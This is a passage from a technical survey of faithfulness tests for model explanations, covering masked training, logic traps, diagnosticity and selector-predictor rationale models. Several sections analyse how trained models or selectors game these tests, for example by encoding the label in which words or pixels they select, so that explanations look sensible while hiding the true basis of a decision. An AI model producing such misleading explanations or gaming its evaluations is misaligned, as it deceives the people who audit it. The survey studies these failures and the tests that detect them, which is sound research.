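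The highest score on SST, 187.3, came from a search for the order of masking that damages performance most. A score above 100 is possible because masking selected words can do more harm than masking all of them. If a model labels "not dull" positive, masking "not" leaves "dull", and the label flips. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar treat this search as a benefit of testing that takes little compute, and call the model "indirectly" explainable. The search optimizes the explanation after training, so it cannot train the model to react to masked words. It could still exploit quirks the model already has, as Zhang and McMillan's search did with images.

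### Masked training in a large language model

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, from the company Guide Labs in August 2026, builds masked training into a language model from the start. It calls an explanation faithful if it meets two conditions:

- Agreement: the explanation's scores predict what happens when someone intervenes on the model, within a set tolerance. If $\Delta\ell$ is the observed change in the output's score before the softmax, and $\widehat{\Delta\ell}$ is the change that the explanation implies, then $|\Delta\ell - \widehat{\Delta\ell}| \le \xi$.
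- Validity: the interventions belong to a family that the model trained on or that its training explicitly allowed for.

Suppose an explanation gives "dull" a score of 2.0, and masking the word lowers the output's score by 1.8. The two numbers agree to within a tolerance of 0.2. Agreement for single words does not guarantee agreement for groups, because when one of two similar words, such as "great" and "liked", is masked, the other can still support the same output.

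Steerling-8B has 8 billion parameters and learns by restoring masked words in text. This training gives the mask symbol a meaning, roughly that nothing is known about this position, and the paper relies on that meaning to meet the validity condition for input words. A separate part of the design provides agreement. Before the last layer, the model splits its internal state into contributions from human-readable concepts, other learned concepts and a remainder. The last layer only adds these up, so changing one concept's contribution while holding the rest fixed changes the output's score by a known amount.

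Guide Labs trained the model on 1.2 trillion tokens, using 320 graphics processors for about 21 days, and then on another 150 billion. Its average benchmark performance came within about 10% of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. The concepts accounted for 87.6% of the total size of the contributions to its outputs, and an AI judge rated how well the concepts matched their descriptions at 3.77 out of 5. In a series of smaller models, four such measures improved with scale. Masking too many words hurt performance. On one general-knowledge benchmark, the model lost about a quarter of its peak score as the share of masked words rose from about half towards 80%.

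All four measures concern the concepts. None of them masks an input word and compares the predicted change with the observed one, so they do not test whether the two agree for explanations that point to words. For those explanations, the paper uses integrated gradients, which moves in small steps from the mask symbol to the actual word. The paper describes these steps as states the model trained on, but the training inputs include only words and mask symbols, not the blends between them.

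The definition also limits what agreement can show. Both conditions use the same family of interventions, so an explanation only has to predict the effects of interventions that training prepared the model for. Training the model to restore masked words does not reward agreement between an explanation and an intervention, so it differs from training the model to pass the test. Still, good results within the family may be weak evidence about interventions outside it.

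Guide Labs ran into this limit when it tried to steer a late version of the model by adding a concept's direction to its internal state. The text did not reliably move towards the concept, and the company traced the failure to not having steered the model during training. The direction was added before the final concept step, so that step's exact arithmetic did not cover how the layers in between would respond to the change. The failure supports the demand for validity and shows that a guarantee of agreement can be narrow.

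### Two kinds of training on masked inputs

The demand for masked training and the warning against training on the test can both be right if they concern different kinds of training. Random masking takes no account of the heatmap, and its loss asks for the correct label. A comprehensiveness loss removes the words that the heatmap marks and asks for less confidence in the label the model gave. With $M$ for a random set of masked words, $y$ for the correct label and the margin left out, the two losses are

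$$L_{\text{random}} = -\log p(y \mid x \setminus M), \qquad L_{\text{comp}} = \log p(\hat y \mid x \setminus r)$$

In the earlier film review, the model's confidence in "positive" was 0.55 without "great" and "liked". If random masking removes these two words, the model's loss is 0.60, and training to reduce it raises the confidence. The comprehensiveness loss for the same text is −0.60, and training to reduce that lowers the confidence instead.

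Random masking also provides a correct answer for text with gaps, which removal tests otherwise lack. If 70% of the training texts that look the same once masked are positive, the average loss is lowest when the model's confidence is 0.70. A model that set its confidence to 0, as Hsia and colleagues' wrapper does, would have an infinite loss. Hase and colleagues' results fit this account. If random masking simply trained the model to score well on the test, comprehensiveness should have risen, but for LIME it fell on every dataset in the table.

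The distinction is less tidy for other kinds of training, as the table shows.

| Training | What goes missing or changes | What the loss rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Random masking | Random words | The correct label |
| Retraining after removal | The heatmap's top words | The correct label |
| Sufficiency loss | All but the heatmap's top words | High confidence in the model's own label |
| Comprehensiveness loss | The heatmap's top words | Low confidence in the model's own label |
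| Moradi and colleagues' equal weights | All attention weights | Low confidence in the model's own output |

Retraining after removal trains the model to predict the correct label from masked inputs, as random masking does. But the heatmap determines which parts of the input are removed, so the positions of the gaps can reveal the label. Training on correct labels therefore does not guarantee a fair test when the masks depend on the explanation.

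When the model's label is correct, a sufficiency loss and random masking both reward confident predictions from fragments, but they differ on fragments that don't indicate the label. Random masking produces "The movie is" from both good and bad reviews, so the model does best by assigning a positive review a probability close to the overall share of positive reviews. A sufficiency loss instead rewards the model for predicting its original label. If the heatmap picks different uninformative words for different labels, the model can learn to infer the label from which words were picked, a problem called encoding.

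Moradi and colleagues' equal-weights term shows that a faithfulness loss need not penalize confidence exactly where the model attended, since the term uses the same altered weights whatever the original weights were. The danger is in the training target, which rewards the model for abandoning its output whenever the weights look unusual.

A safer rule is to choose masks independently of the explanation and train the model to predict the correct answer. Hase and colleagues' training and masked fine-tuning both follow this rule. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar also use predictions on complete and randomly masked texts to decide when to stop training, so the faithfulness score does not affect which model they choose. Trying many masking schedules and keeping the one with the best faithfulness score would break the rule, even if the loss stayed the same.

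Even a model that follows the rule can give a high score to a bad explanation if someone trains the explanation separately. The EVAL-X test uses a second model, trained on randomly masked texts, to predict the label from the selected words. Its designers meant it to detect encoding, but Hsia and colleagues found two simple encoding schemes that got the best possible scores.

Adding random masking to a faithfulness loss would not necessarily cancel the harm either. With masking rates spread evenly from 0% to 100%, random masking would remove only "great" and "liked" from the eight-word review in about one of every 250 masked copies. A comprehensiveness loss that removes the top two words would remove them every time the heatmap ranked them highest. A model trained on both losses could learn to handle nearly all random gaps sensibly and still lower its confidence for the gaps that the test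 creates.

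## Three logic traps in faithfulness tests

Familiar inputs make a test fairer, but people can still draw conclusions that its result doesn't support. Ju and colleagues describe three such errors, which they call logic traps: treating human annotations as the correct explanation, using one attribution method to judge another, and counting an explanation as unfaithful because it changed when the model's reasoning had changed too. Using a test with one of these flaws as a training loss teaches the model whatever the test actually measures, which may not be faithfulness.

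### Human annotations as the truth

A network may reach its label from something no person would use, and a faithful heatmap would then look wrong to people. Yet researchers often defend an attribution method by showing that it highlights what a person would highlight. Ju and colleagues discuss one case in which a method's developers applied it to a review containing the words "used to be my favorite". The developers argued that their method was better than its rivals because only it marked "favorite" as positive and "used to be" as negative.

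To show how differently a model can work, Ju and colleagues trained BERT on RACE, a dataset in which the model reads a passage and picks one of four answers to a question. BERT answered 65.7% of the questions correctly. When they replaced every question with an empty string, it still gave its original answer in 64.0% of cases, and in most of those its confidence fell by less than 0.1. It kept 68.4% of its correct answers, so it was right at least 45% of the time without seeing the question, compared with 25% for guessing.

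The experiment does not prove that the model ignores the question when there is one. Deleting the question is itself an erasure test, so it can miss the question's influence if the passage and options support the same answer. An empty question is also an unfamiliar input. Even so, a faithful heatmap of this model might give little weight to the question, which a person asked to mark the evidence would surely include.

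Ju and colleagues accept agreement with human annotations as some evidence of faithfulness for methods based on gradients or erasure, although they do not count disagreement as evidence against it. These methods do not use the annotations, so if their heatmaps resemble them, the resemblance may well come from the model. But it can also have other causes. Sarpong and Commey describe a check in which researchers replace a model's parameters with random numbers and see whether the heatmap changes. Heatmaps from guided backpropagation, a well-known method, fail this check, so they may look sensible because of the picture rather than the model.

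Annotations are a more reliable standard when researchers control what the model learns. Sarpong and Commey recommend adding known shortcut words to the training texts, verifying that the trained model uses them, and checking whether the heatmap ranks them near the top.

If the training loss includes the annotations, the heatmap's agreement with them is no longer evidence of faithfulness, because the loss trains plausibility and could produce that agreement by itself.

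### Training heatmaps to match object outlines

Hundal, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *CAMAL*, train image classifiers in this way and claim greater faithfulness as a result. They use segmentation masks, which mark the pixels that belong to an object. What they call attention is not a set of attention weights but a heatmap from Grad-CAM, a method that adds up a network's internal feature maps, each weighted by how strongly the score for a class responds to it. If $h_{\text{in}}$ is the average heat inside the object and $h_{\text{out}}$ the average outside, the loss is

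$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda\,(h_{\text{out}} - h_{\text{in}})$$

with $\lambda = 1$ in the image classification experiments.

Suppose a cat covers 40% of a picture and the model recognizes its breed from an ear that covers 5%. A heatmap with 1 on the ear and 0 elsewhere has an average of 0.05/0.40 = 0.125 inside the cat and 0 outside, so it adds −0.125 to the loss. A heatmap with 1 on the whole cat and 0 elsewhere adds −1. Training therefore favors the second heatmap, even though the first describes this model correctly. Hundal and colleagues acknowledge that some researchers think part of an object is enough for a correct decision, but they side with those who want models to consider all of it. Their view of how models should work is not evidence of how a particular model works.

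They trained six networks on three datasets: breast ultrasound scans, pets and flowers. The overlap between heatmap and object, on a scale from 0 to 100, rose in all 18 combinations, including from 7.9 to 79.9 for one vision transformer on pets. They then ran two faithfulness tests that were not in the loss. One, the insertion test that Zhang and McMillan studied, restores pixels in order of heat. The other removes pixels in that order and records how quickly the model's confidence falls. The table shows how the area under each confidence curve changed.

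| Compared with | Removing pixels (lower is better) | Restoring pixels (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Training on regions from CLIP | −39% | +35.3% |
| Ordinary training | −13.6% | +6.4% |

The improvement of over 35% claimed in the abstract comes from the first row. CLIP is a general model trained to match pictures with text, and Hundal and colleagues found that the regions it picks out can be fragmented or wrong. For a ResNet on pets, training on these regions gave an overlap of 2.5, compared with 10.8 for ordinary training. The second row is therefore the fairer comparison, and its gains are much smaller.

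Those smaller gains are still better evidence than the overlap, because one area fell and the other rose. Both would have fallen if training had just made the networks fragile when pixels are missing, and both would have risen if it had just made them more confident.

However, almost any competent pet classifier will lose confidence when the pet disappears, so an outline drawn by someone who knew nothing about the classifier might do well on both tests. To check this, one could run the tests on an ordinary network, removing and restoring pixels in the order given by the human mask. If the curves improved as much as they did for CAMAL, the gain would come from putting the object first, and would be little evidence that a heatmap reflects how its own network works.

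Results from the ordinary networks also suggest that training may have improved the Grad-CAM maps more than the classifier. For example, an ordinary ConvNeXt identified the correct breed for 72.8% of pets with an overlap of only 3.7. It could hardly have done that by relying mostly on the background, so its Grad-CAM maps probably misrepresented what it used.

Training changed some predictions. ConvNeXt's accuracy on ultrasound scans rose from 71.9% to 83.8%, though the vision transformer's accuracy on pets fell from 86.6% to 84.0%. But the test pictures came from the same datasets as the training pictures, so a network could still have used any shortcut the two sets shared. When Dembinsky and colleagues made shortcuts random, they found that training on outlines had improved the heatmaps far more than the accuracy. CAMAL's results support a modest improvement on removal and restoration, but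 they do not establish that the networks now base their predictions on the regions their heatmaps highlight.

### One attribution method as the judge of another

The second trap concerns tests that remove words. If the heatmap's top-scored word is $i$ and a test removes only that word, its comprehensiveness is

$$m(x)_j - m(x \setminus \{i\})_j$$

Leave-one-out, an attribution method also known as occlusion or word omission, uses exactly this number as each word's importance. If attention and leave-one-out rank different words first, attention gets the lower score, even if it describes the model more accurately. Ju and colleagues conclude that such tests measure the similarity between two attribution methods, not faithfulness.

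They tested this with a BERT model for film review sentences and three methods that alter the input. Leave-one-out deletes a word. Marg replaces it with other words, in proportion to the probability BERT assigns them. HEDGE scores a phrase by replacing everything else with a padding symbol, which normally fills empty space. Each test altered 20% of the words.

| Change to the text | Score | Leave-one-out | Marg | HEDGE | Winner |
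|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Important words deleted | Fall in confidence, higher is better | 0.541 | 0.477 | 0.466 | Leave-one-out |
| Important words deleted | Area under the curve, lower is better | 0.526 | 0.588 | 0.638 | Leave-one-out |
| Important words replaced | Fall in confidence, higher is better | 0.378 | 0.391 | 0.324 | Marg |
| Important words replaced | Area under the curve, lower is better | 0.666 | 0.617 | 0.702 | Marg |
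| Unimportant words padded | Adapted first score, higher is better | 0.935 | 0.928 | 0.978 | HEDGE |
| Unimportant words padded | Adapted area, higher is better | 0.896 | 0.874 | 0.984 | HEDGE |

Each method wins when the test alters words the same way the method does, so a research team could choose a test that favors its own method without falsifying any result. HEDGE's win is harder to interpret than the other two because Ju and colleagues changed two things at once. They switched to padding, and they altered unimportant words (sufficiency) instead of important ones (comprehensiveness). HEDGE also came last in all four other tests, so the choice of test does not reverse every comparison.

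If single-word removal becomes a training loss and only the heatmap can change, attention learns to imitate leave-one-out scores, which underrate redundant words. In the earlier film review, the heatmap would show "great" as almost irrelevant because "liked" was also there. Training attention to imitate these scores also seems pointless, since anyone who wants them can compute them directly.

Moradi and colleagues' zeroing loss trains the model so that setting its largest attention weight to zero has a large effect. Zeroing an attention weight is leave-one-out applied to a hidden state, so training can bring attention and leave-one-out into agreement by changing the model they are supposed to describe.

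### What a measured effect can answer

Leave-one-out is arguably more than another attribution method, because it measures the effect of removing a word. If a word's influence means the effect of such an intervention, an explanation should predict that measurement. On that definition, deleting a word, replacing it and padding everything else test different things about the model, so their results need not agree.

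Sarpong and Commey illustrate this with a model that multiplies two numbers, both equal to 1. Integrated gradients compares the input with a reference point. If the reference is (0, 0), each number gets half the credit for the output. If the reference is (1, 0), the second number gets all of it, because only that number differs from the reference. Neither answer is wrong, and Sarpong and Commey argue that a disagreement between two methods reveals something about the model only to the extent that the methods share choices like the reference point.

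This answers part of the objection. If someone reports that deleting these words lowers the model's confidence by 0.41, that is a real measurement. Calling the heatmap faithful is a further claim about how the model processed the complete text, and as we saw with the wrapper, a model can treat altered text by entirely different rules.

### Searching for the best-scoring explanation

In *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, Zhou and Shah (2022) accept that tests and explanations are two uses of the same idea. They ask why we shouldn't search for the highest-scoring explanation if a high score really means a good explanation.

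For some tests, no search is needed. Leave-one-out always gets a perfect score of 1 on a test that correlates a heatmap's scores with the effect of removing each word. Zhou and Shah also call it optimal on a test of whether removing the top word changes the label. That is true with two labels but not always with more, because a small fall in confidence can change the label if one other label gains all the lost confidence.

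For their main experiment, they subtracted sufficiency from comprehensiveness and averaged the result over every possible cut-off, from no words to all of them. This score depends only on how a heatmap ranks the words. A sentence of 19 words, the average length in their film review data, has about $10^{17}$ possible rankings, so they used a shortcut called beam search. It tries each word in first place, keeps up to 100 of the best partial rankings, extends each with every remaining word in turn, and repeats until every word has a rank.

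The table compares the result with other explanations of the same RoBERTa model. The last column gives the share of words that must be removed, in order of importance, before the label changes.

| Explanation | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Removing top word changes label (higher is better) | Words removed before label changes (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
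| Beam search | 0.740 | 0.020 | 25.0% | 25.2% |
| LIME | 0.682 | 0.033 | 25.5% | 28.1% |
| Leave-one-out | 0.509 | 0.040 | 26.4% | 40.6% |
| Gradients | 0.327 | 0.108 | 10.5% | 54.5% |
| Random scores | 0.218 | 0.212 | 3.4% | 72.3% |

Leave-one-out scores far below the best method on comprehensiveness, so the identity behind the second trap is exact only when a test removes one word. A test that removes several words measures their combined effects, which leave-one-out misses.

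Zhou and Shah also checked whether Goodhart's law had undermined their search. The search did not use the last two columns, yet its explanations did about as well as any on the first and best on the second. The explanations remained the best on comprehensiveness even after their rankings were scrambled with considerable random noise. If the search had mainly exploited words that matter only in one odd combination, the scores should have collapsed. Zhou and Shah conclude that the evidence largely dispels the concern.

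The two extra tests are not very independent, though, because both also delete words from the same model's input, and the last one deletes them in the same order as comprehensiveness does. Zhou and Shah ran a better check. They gave the texts random labels and then planted words that revealed the labels, so a model could only succeed by using those words. The table shows the share of the planted words that each explanation ranked at the top. The SHAP method averages a word's effect over many combinations of the other words.

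| Planted evidence | Beam search | LIME | SHAP | Random scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One word, for both labels | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.06 |
| A sentence, for both labels | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.25 |
| A sentence, for one label only | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.24 |
| Replaced words, for both labels | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.27 |
| Replaced words, for one label only | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.62 | 0.28 |

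The search did best when the planted sentence appeared for only one label, because removing that sentence produced a text like those with the other label. When each label had its own planted sentence, removing it left a text unlike those with either label, and the search did worse than LIME. The explanation with the best test score was therefore not always the best at finding the known cause.

These results also weaken one reason to train with a faithfulness loss. If the goal is only a better-scoring heatmap for an existing model, a search can find one without changing the model. The full search took 4.4 seconds per sentence, slightly less than LIME, and a version that kept only one partial ranking at a time took 0.4 seconds and still beat LIME. A trained heatmap could be much faster on long texts, since the full search would have to consider about 2 million partial rankings for a 200-word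 review. Apart from speed, the reason to train would be to improve the model, and a search on a fixed model can't test whether training does that.

Zhou and Shah point out that the identity also works in reverse, so any attribution method can be turned into a test on which it gets the top score. The test rates each heatmap by how close it is to that method's own. They would rather measure whether explanations help people with a practical task, such as finding a false pattern that a model has learned, though they note that recent studies cast doubt on how much explanations help.

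### Comparing tests by how they treat random explanations

If different tests favor different explanations, researchers need some way to choose between the tests. Chan, Kong and Liang (2022) give an example of such a conflict in *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods*. For the sentence "A cop story that understands the medium amazingly well", one test ranked LIME first of four explanations and leave-one-out last, while another test, sufficiency, ranked them exactly the other way round.

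Their solution is a property called diagnosticity. For a test $F$ and two explanations $u$ and $v$ of the same prediction, it is

$$D(F) = P(F \text{ prefers } u \mid u \text{ is more faithful than } v)$$

Nobody knows for certain which of two explanations is more faithful, so Chan and colleagues paired explanations from real attribution methods with random scores and assumed that the real ones were almost always better. If that assumption holds for at least 95% of pairs, the exceptions shift the estimate by at most 5 percentage points. They used 8,000 pairs for each combination of three datasets and two models. The table gives averages over the datasets, in percent.

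| Test | BERT | Convolutional network |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 76.7 | 75.5 |
| Sufficiency | 73.6 | 75.1 |
| Correlation as important words are added | 73.3 | 74.9 |
| Correlation as single words are removed | 66.9 | 71.0 |
| Share of words removed before the label changes | 67.6 | 64.0 |
| Whether removing the top word changes the label | 8.1 | 10.5 |

The last test scores so low mainly because removing one word usually leaves the label the same for both explanations, and a tie does not count as preferring the real one. Chan and colleagues recommend comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which also need only five runs of the model per text, compared with an average of 193 for the correlation tests on long film reviews. Needing so few runs also makes them attractive as training losses.

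Comprehensiveness, the best of the six, still did not rank the real explanation above the random one in about a quarter of the pairs. Its result on a single text is therefore weak evidence, although averaging over many texts helps. Random scores are also easy to beat. An explanation that highlighted emotional words from a dictionary, without using the model, would probably beat them too. A test can therefore have high diagnosticity and still not distinguish a faithful heatmap from a merely plausible one.

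The second trap also affects the ranking. The real explanations came from six procedures, and two of them, leave-one-out and LIME, work by removing words. A test that also removes words may score well partly because it agrees with those two. The other four procedures use gradients, so this cannot easily explain the whole result, but separate figures for the two groups would help show how much it explains.

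A test's diagnosticity also depends on the model being tested. Chan and colleagues measured it on models that had not been trained to pass these tests. With Hsia and colleagues' wrapper, even random words could score higher than the best real explanation had scored without it. A test that identifies random explanations of ordinary models may therefore fail to do so for a model trained to pass it.

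### Blaming the explanation when the reasoning changed

The third trap arises in consistency tests. Researchers change a few words of a text without changing its meaning, check that the model still gives the same label, and compare the heatmaps for the two versions. If the heatmaps differ, they call the attribution method unreliable. In one study that Ju and colleagues discuss, researchers changed fewer than 10% of the words and found large changes in the explanations from integrated gradients and LIME, which they took as a sign that both methods are fragile.

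A model may reach the same label through different reasoning. With only two labels, even a model that reasoned at random would give the same label twice half the time. A faithful heatmap should change when the reasoning changes, but the consistency test would then penalize it for changing.

To demonstrate that this happens, Ju and colleagues built a two-stage classifier. They could not use an attribution method because the reliability of those methods was the point in dispute. The first stage of the classifier selects some of the words, and the second predicts the label from those words alone, so the selected words show what information the second stage used. On SST-2, a set of film review sentences, the model selected 20% of the words and was 85.6% accurate.

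Ju and colleagues then replaced words with synonyms, searching for versions that kept the label but made the selected words as different as possible. When they changed 10% of the words, 31.8% of the sentences had a version in which the model selected none of the same words, even counting synonyms as the same. When they changed 20%, the share rose to 50.5%. (They also report the average overlap, but in two tables that contradict each other.)

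These figures come from a search for the worst case, so an ordinary paraphrase would presumably change the selection less often. The model also selects only about four words in a 19-word sentence, which makes it easier to replace the whole selection than in a long review. And a model that must keep or drop each word may be more sensitive to rewording than one that gives every word a weight. The experiment still shows that the same meaning and the same label do not guarantee the same reasons.

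A correct explanation can be inconsistent. Suppose a model outputs the larger of two numbers. For the input (1.00, 0.99), its gradient is (1, 0), so a gradient heatmap assigns all the importance to the first number. If the second number rises to 1.01, the gradient becomes (0, 1) and the heatmap reverses. The output rises only from 1.00 to 1.01, and both heatmaps correctly show which number determines it. Sarpong and Commey describe the same effect in common neural networks, which consist of many linear pieces. Crossing from one piece to the next can change the gradient abruptly while the output hardly changes.

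A loss that rewards consistency, such as the one Xie and colleagues used, would penalize this correct reversal. Training could change the model so that it uses the same evidence in both cases, which may be a real improvement, but it could also make the heatmap less sensitive to what the model does. In the extreme case, a heatmap that gives every word the same weight is perfectly consistent under synonym changes and explains nothing. The check with random parameters would expose this, because the heatmap would stay the same when the model no longer worked.

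Smoothing is a milder way to gain consistency. If we repeatedly add random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to both numbers and average the gradients, the heatmap is about (0.53, 0.47) for the first input and (0.47, 0.53) for the second, so it barely changes between them. Whether smoothing makes the heatmap less faithful depends on the question we use it to answer. In the table, we lower the first number of the input (1.00, 0.99) and compare the predicted fall in the output with the actual one.

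| First number lowered by | Actual fall | Predicted by the gradient | Predicted by the smoothed gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.003 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.053 |

The original gradient is exactly right for the tiny change, and the smoothed one is closer for the larger change, where the second number dominates. Sarpong and Commey argue more generally that stability and faithfulness need not conflict, and that smoothing can improve both when the test averages over nearby inputs. The conflict is between describing the model at one input and describing it over a neighborhood. A consistency loss favors describing the neighborhood, even when a reader wants to know about one particular text.

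Ju and colleagues suggest making the test fairer by first making the model steadier, for example by training it to resist misleading changes to its input, and by excluding low-confidence predictions. Both steps should help, but by their own argument, a model trained to keep its label under such changes may not keep its reasons. Their two-stage classifier avoids this uncertainty about which words its second stage used, because that stage receives no others.

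## Faithful by construction or faithful by evaluation

The selected words in Ju and colleagues' classifier are faithful by construction, meaning the model's design guarantees a stated link between the explanation and the output. Most of the explanations discussed so far are at best faithful by evaluation, meaning people consider them faithful because they passed tests.

Training on a faithfulness test falls between faithfulness by construction and faithfulness by evaluation. It changes the model, as a new design does, but the only evidence that the attention is faithful is still test scores. Moradi and colleagues' fine-tuning, for example, left the decoder able to predict words from the preceding English. A design that ruled this out would not need pass rates as proof, but it would probably translate badly because a decoder needs access to the words it has already generated.

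### A selector and a separate predictor

In text classification, models built to be faithful by construction usually have two parts. A selector picks some of the words, and a predictor labels the text using only those words. The selected words, often called a rationale, serve as the explanation.

Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, trained the two parts together. For each word $t$, their selector makes a yes-or-no choice $z_t$, where 1 means that the predictor sees the word. If $y$ is the correct rating and $\tilde y$ the predicted one, training lowers the average of

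$$\|\tilde y - y\|^2 + \lambda_1 \sum_t z_t + \lambda_2 \sum_t |z_t - z_{t-1}|$$

The squared error penalizes inaccurate predictions, $\lambda_1$ is the penalty for each selected word, and $\lambda_2$ is the penalty for each switch between selected and unselected words, which favors whole phrases. In the paper's main experiment, $\lambda_2$ was twice $\lambda_1$. In the earlier review, "The movie is great. I really liked it.", selecting "great" and "liked" adds a penalty of $10\lambda_1$ for two words and four switches. Selecting "really liked" adds only $6\lambda_1$, because it has two switches. The selector would therefore learn to pick the phrase unless "great" made the prediction noticeably better.

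Nobody tells the selector which words are right. It learns through reinforcement learning, which favors selections with a low total cost.

Lei and colleagues tested the method on beer reviews that rate appearance, smell and other aspects separately. In about 1,000 of the reviews, annotators had marked which sentences discuss which aspect. Of the words that the selector picked to predict the appearance rating, 96.3% came from sentences about appearance, compared with 80.6% of the words with the highest weights in an attention model. The gap was smaller for smell (95.1% against 88.4%) and similar for palate (80.2% against 65.3%). These figures measure plausibility, since they compare the words with human annotations, so the argument that the method is faithful depends on its design.

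Training the two parts together can be unstable. Jain, Pinter and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*, repeated it from different random starting points on sentences from film reviews, and one version's F1 score ranged from 0.49 to 0.83. Their own method, FRESH, trains the parts separately:

1. Train an ordinary BERT classifier on complete texts.
2. Use it to score every word, for example by its attention weights or gradients.
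3. Keep the highest-scoring words, or the highest-scoring unbroken span, up to a fixed share of the text.
4. Train a new BERT classifier on the kept words alone, and use this one for the predictions.

The table gives average F1 scores for the best version of each method.

| Dataset | Share of text kept | Full text | Lei and colleagues' method | FRESH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film review sentences (SST) | 20% | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.81 |
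| News topics (AGNews) | 20% | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| Medical trials (Evidence Inference) | 10% | 0.73 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Film reviews (Movies) | 30% | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| Reading comprehension (MultiRC) | 20% | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.67 |

FRESH came close to the full-text model on three datasets but lost 9 points on SST, where the sentences are so short that 20% of one is three or four words. The comparison with the older method slightly favors FRESH, because its score is the best of four versions and the older method's is the best of two.

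A high F1 score shows that the kept words are enough to predict the label, but other words might predict it as well. Jain and colleagues asked people to label 100 film reviews from excerpts. People labelled 92% of the reviews correctly from the spans that FRESH had picked, and 84% from random spans of the same length. Almost any 30% of a long film review seems to be enough to tell whether the reviewer liked the film.

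### The exact guarantee

Write $S(x)$ for the words selected from a text $x$, and $P$ for the predictor. The output is $\hat y = P(S(x))$, so for any two texts

$$S(x) = S(x') \;\Rightarrow\; \hat y(x) = \hat y(x')$$

If two texts have the same selected words, the predictor gives the same output however much the rest of the texts differ, because unselected words cannot reach it directly. This holds for every text, including unfamiliar ones, and for a predictor of any complexity. Test scores add no further evidence of this, since a score can follow from the design itself. Sufficiency, for example, is zero by definition if we give the selected words straight to the predictor.

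An unselected word can still affect the output indirectly, by changing which words are selected. Suppose the selector picks only "liked" from the review above, and the output is "positive". If we change "great" to "awful", the selector may pick "awful" instead, making the output "negative". In that case, "great" affected the original output without appearing in its explanation.

The guarantee also covers only the new classifier. Jain and colleagues stress that the attention weights in step 2 need not be faithful to the model that computed them, since the new classifier reads only the kept words. FRESH uses attention to choose the new classifier's input and explains that classifier's predictions, but it does not make the original model's attention faithful.

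### Why soft attention has no such guarantee

Ordinary attention is "soft", meaning that it gives every position some weight instead of selecting some and dropping the rest. A word with a low weight, which looks pale in a heatmap, can still contribute a lot if its hidden state is large. For example, a weight of 0.01 on a hidden state of −300 adds −3 to the weighted average, as much as a weight of 1 on a hidden state of −3.

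Sparsemax can set small weights to exactly zero, which removes some hidden states from the average but not necessarily the influence of their words. Suppose that in "truly dull film" all of the weight is on "film", and the encoder has added the −3 from "dull" to the hidden state at "film". The average is then −3, and the probability of a positive label is 0.05. The heatmap shows only "film", but the output depends on "dull". FRESH avoids this by giving the new classifier the kept words instead of their hidden states, so the classifier has to compute its own.

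Soft attention can provide a different guarantee if nothing mixes the words beforehand. As in model A, each weight then shows how strongly the final sum responds to its word's evidence, as long as the weights stay fixed. Adding a faithfulness loss provides neither guarantee, because it leaves the softmax and the encoder in place.

### How a selection can encode the label

The guarantee does not limit what the selector does with the full text. Hsia and colleagues give the example of a selector that outputs a period when it judges a text positive and a comma when it judges it negative. The predictor can then recover the label perfectly from the punctuation mark. The guarantee still holds because the predictor saw only that mark, but the selector made the whole decision, and its explanation contains none of the evidence. This is encoding, in which the selector signals the label through its choice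 of words rather than through the evidence they contain.

An encoded explanation can also look sensible. *The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models* (Zheng, Booth and colleagues, 2021) starts with an opaque classifier that reads the whole text. A selector then picks the first word if the classifier's answer is positive and the first two words if it is negative, so the predictor only has to count the words. The paper then changes the selector so that it picks the three most positive or the three most negative words, depending on the classifier's answer. If the classifier labelled a film review negative because of the director's name, readers would see "dull", "weak" and "slow", and nothing would look wrong. A single network could learn to imitate both the classifier and the selector, leaving no separate classifier for an inspector to find.

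Training the two parts together rewards encoding. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) proves this for a simple case. If the input fully determines the label, there are at least as many input features as labels, and the objective penalizes each selected feature, then the optimal solution never selects more than one feature. The selector can assign a position to each label and reveal only that position. The predictor can then identify the label from the position alone, without using the feature's value.

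Training doesn't always reach the theoretical optimum, but Jethani and colleagues also observed encoding in practice. They used L2X, an existing method that trains the selector and predictor together, to classify 784-pixel images of handwritten digits. L2X was 96.0% accurate when its predictor received a single pixel, compared with 97.8% for a model that received the whole image. One pixel can't contain that much evidence, so the selector must have classified the digit and encoded the answer in its choice of pixel.

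The selection can also omit a relevant feature without containing anything that looks like a code. Jethani and colleagues give the example of a patient with chest pain. If a troponin blood test is abnormal, a heart scan is the best guide to the patient's risk of dying. If the test is normal, a chest X-ray may be more useful. A selector can use the blood test to choose between the two images and show the predictor only the more useful one, so the explanation omits the blood test even though it matters for every patient. In artificial data where one variable similarly determined which others mattered, three jointly trained methods included that variable in only 24% to 62% of their selections.

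### A test for encoding and its defeat

Jethani and colleagues developed EVAL-X, the test for encoding mentioned earlier. They train a separate evaluator to predict the correct label from inputs with about half of the features hidden at random. The evaluator is not trained on the selector's choices, so it cannot learn a code. They then give it only the selected features. If it predicts the label much less accurately than the original system does, the selection must have carried information that the features do not contain. With the single pixels L2X selected, the evaluator's accuracy was 11.4%, close to the 10% expected from guessing among ten digits.

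They also propose REAL-X, a selector and predictor in which the predictor is trained on random selections so that it cannot learn a code from the selector's choices. REAL-X was 93.8% accurate on the digits, and the evaluator was 86.7% accurate with its selections, compared with 56.9% for the next best method. But the evaluator and REAL-X's predictor learn in the same way from the same data, and REAL-X's selector is trained to find features from which that predictor can infer the label, so its training objective is very close to the test. REAL-X also always included the branching variable in the artificial data, which is better evidence because that score was not part of its training.

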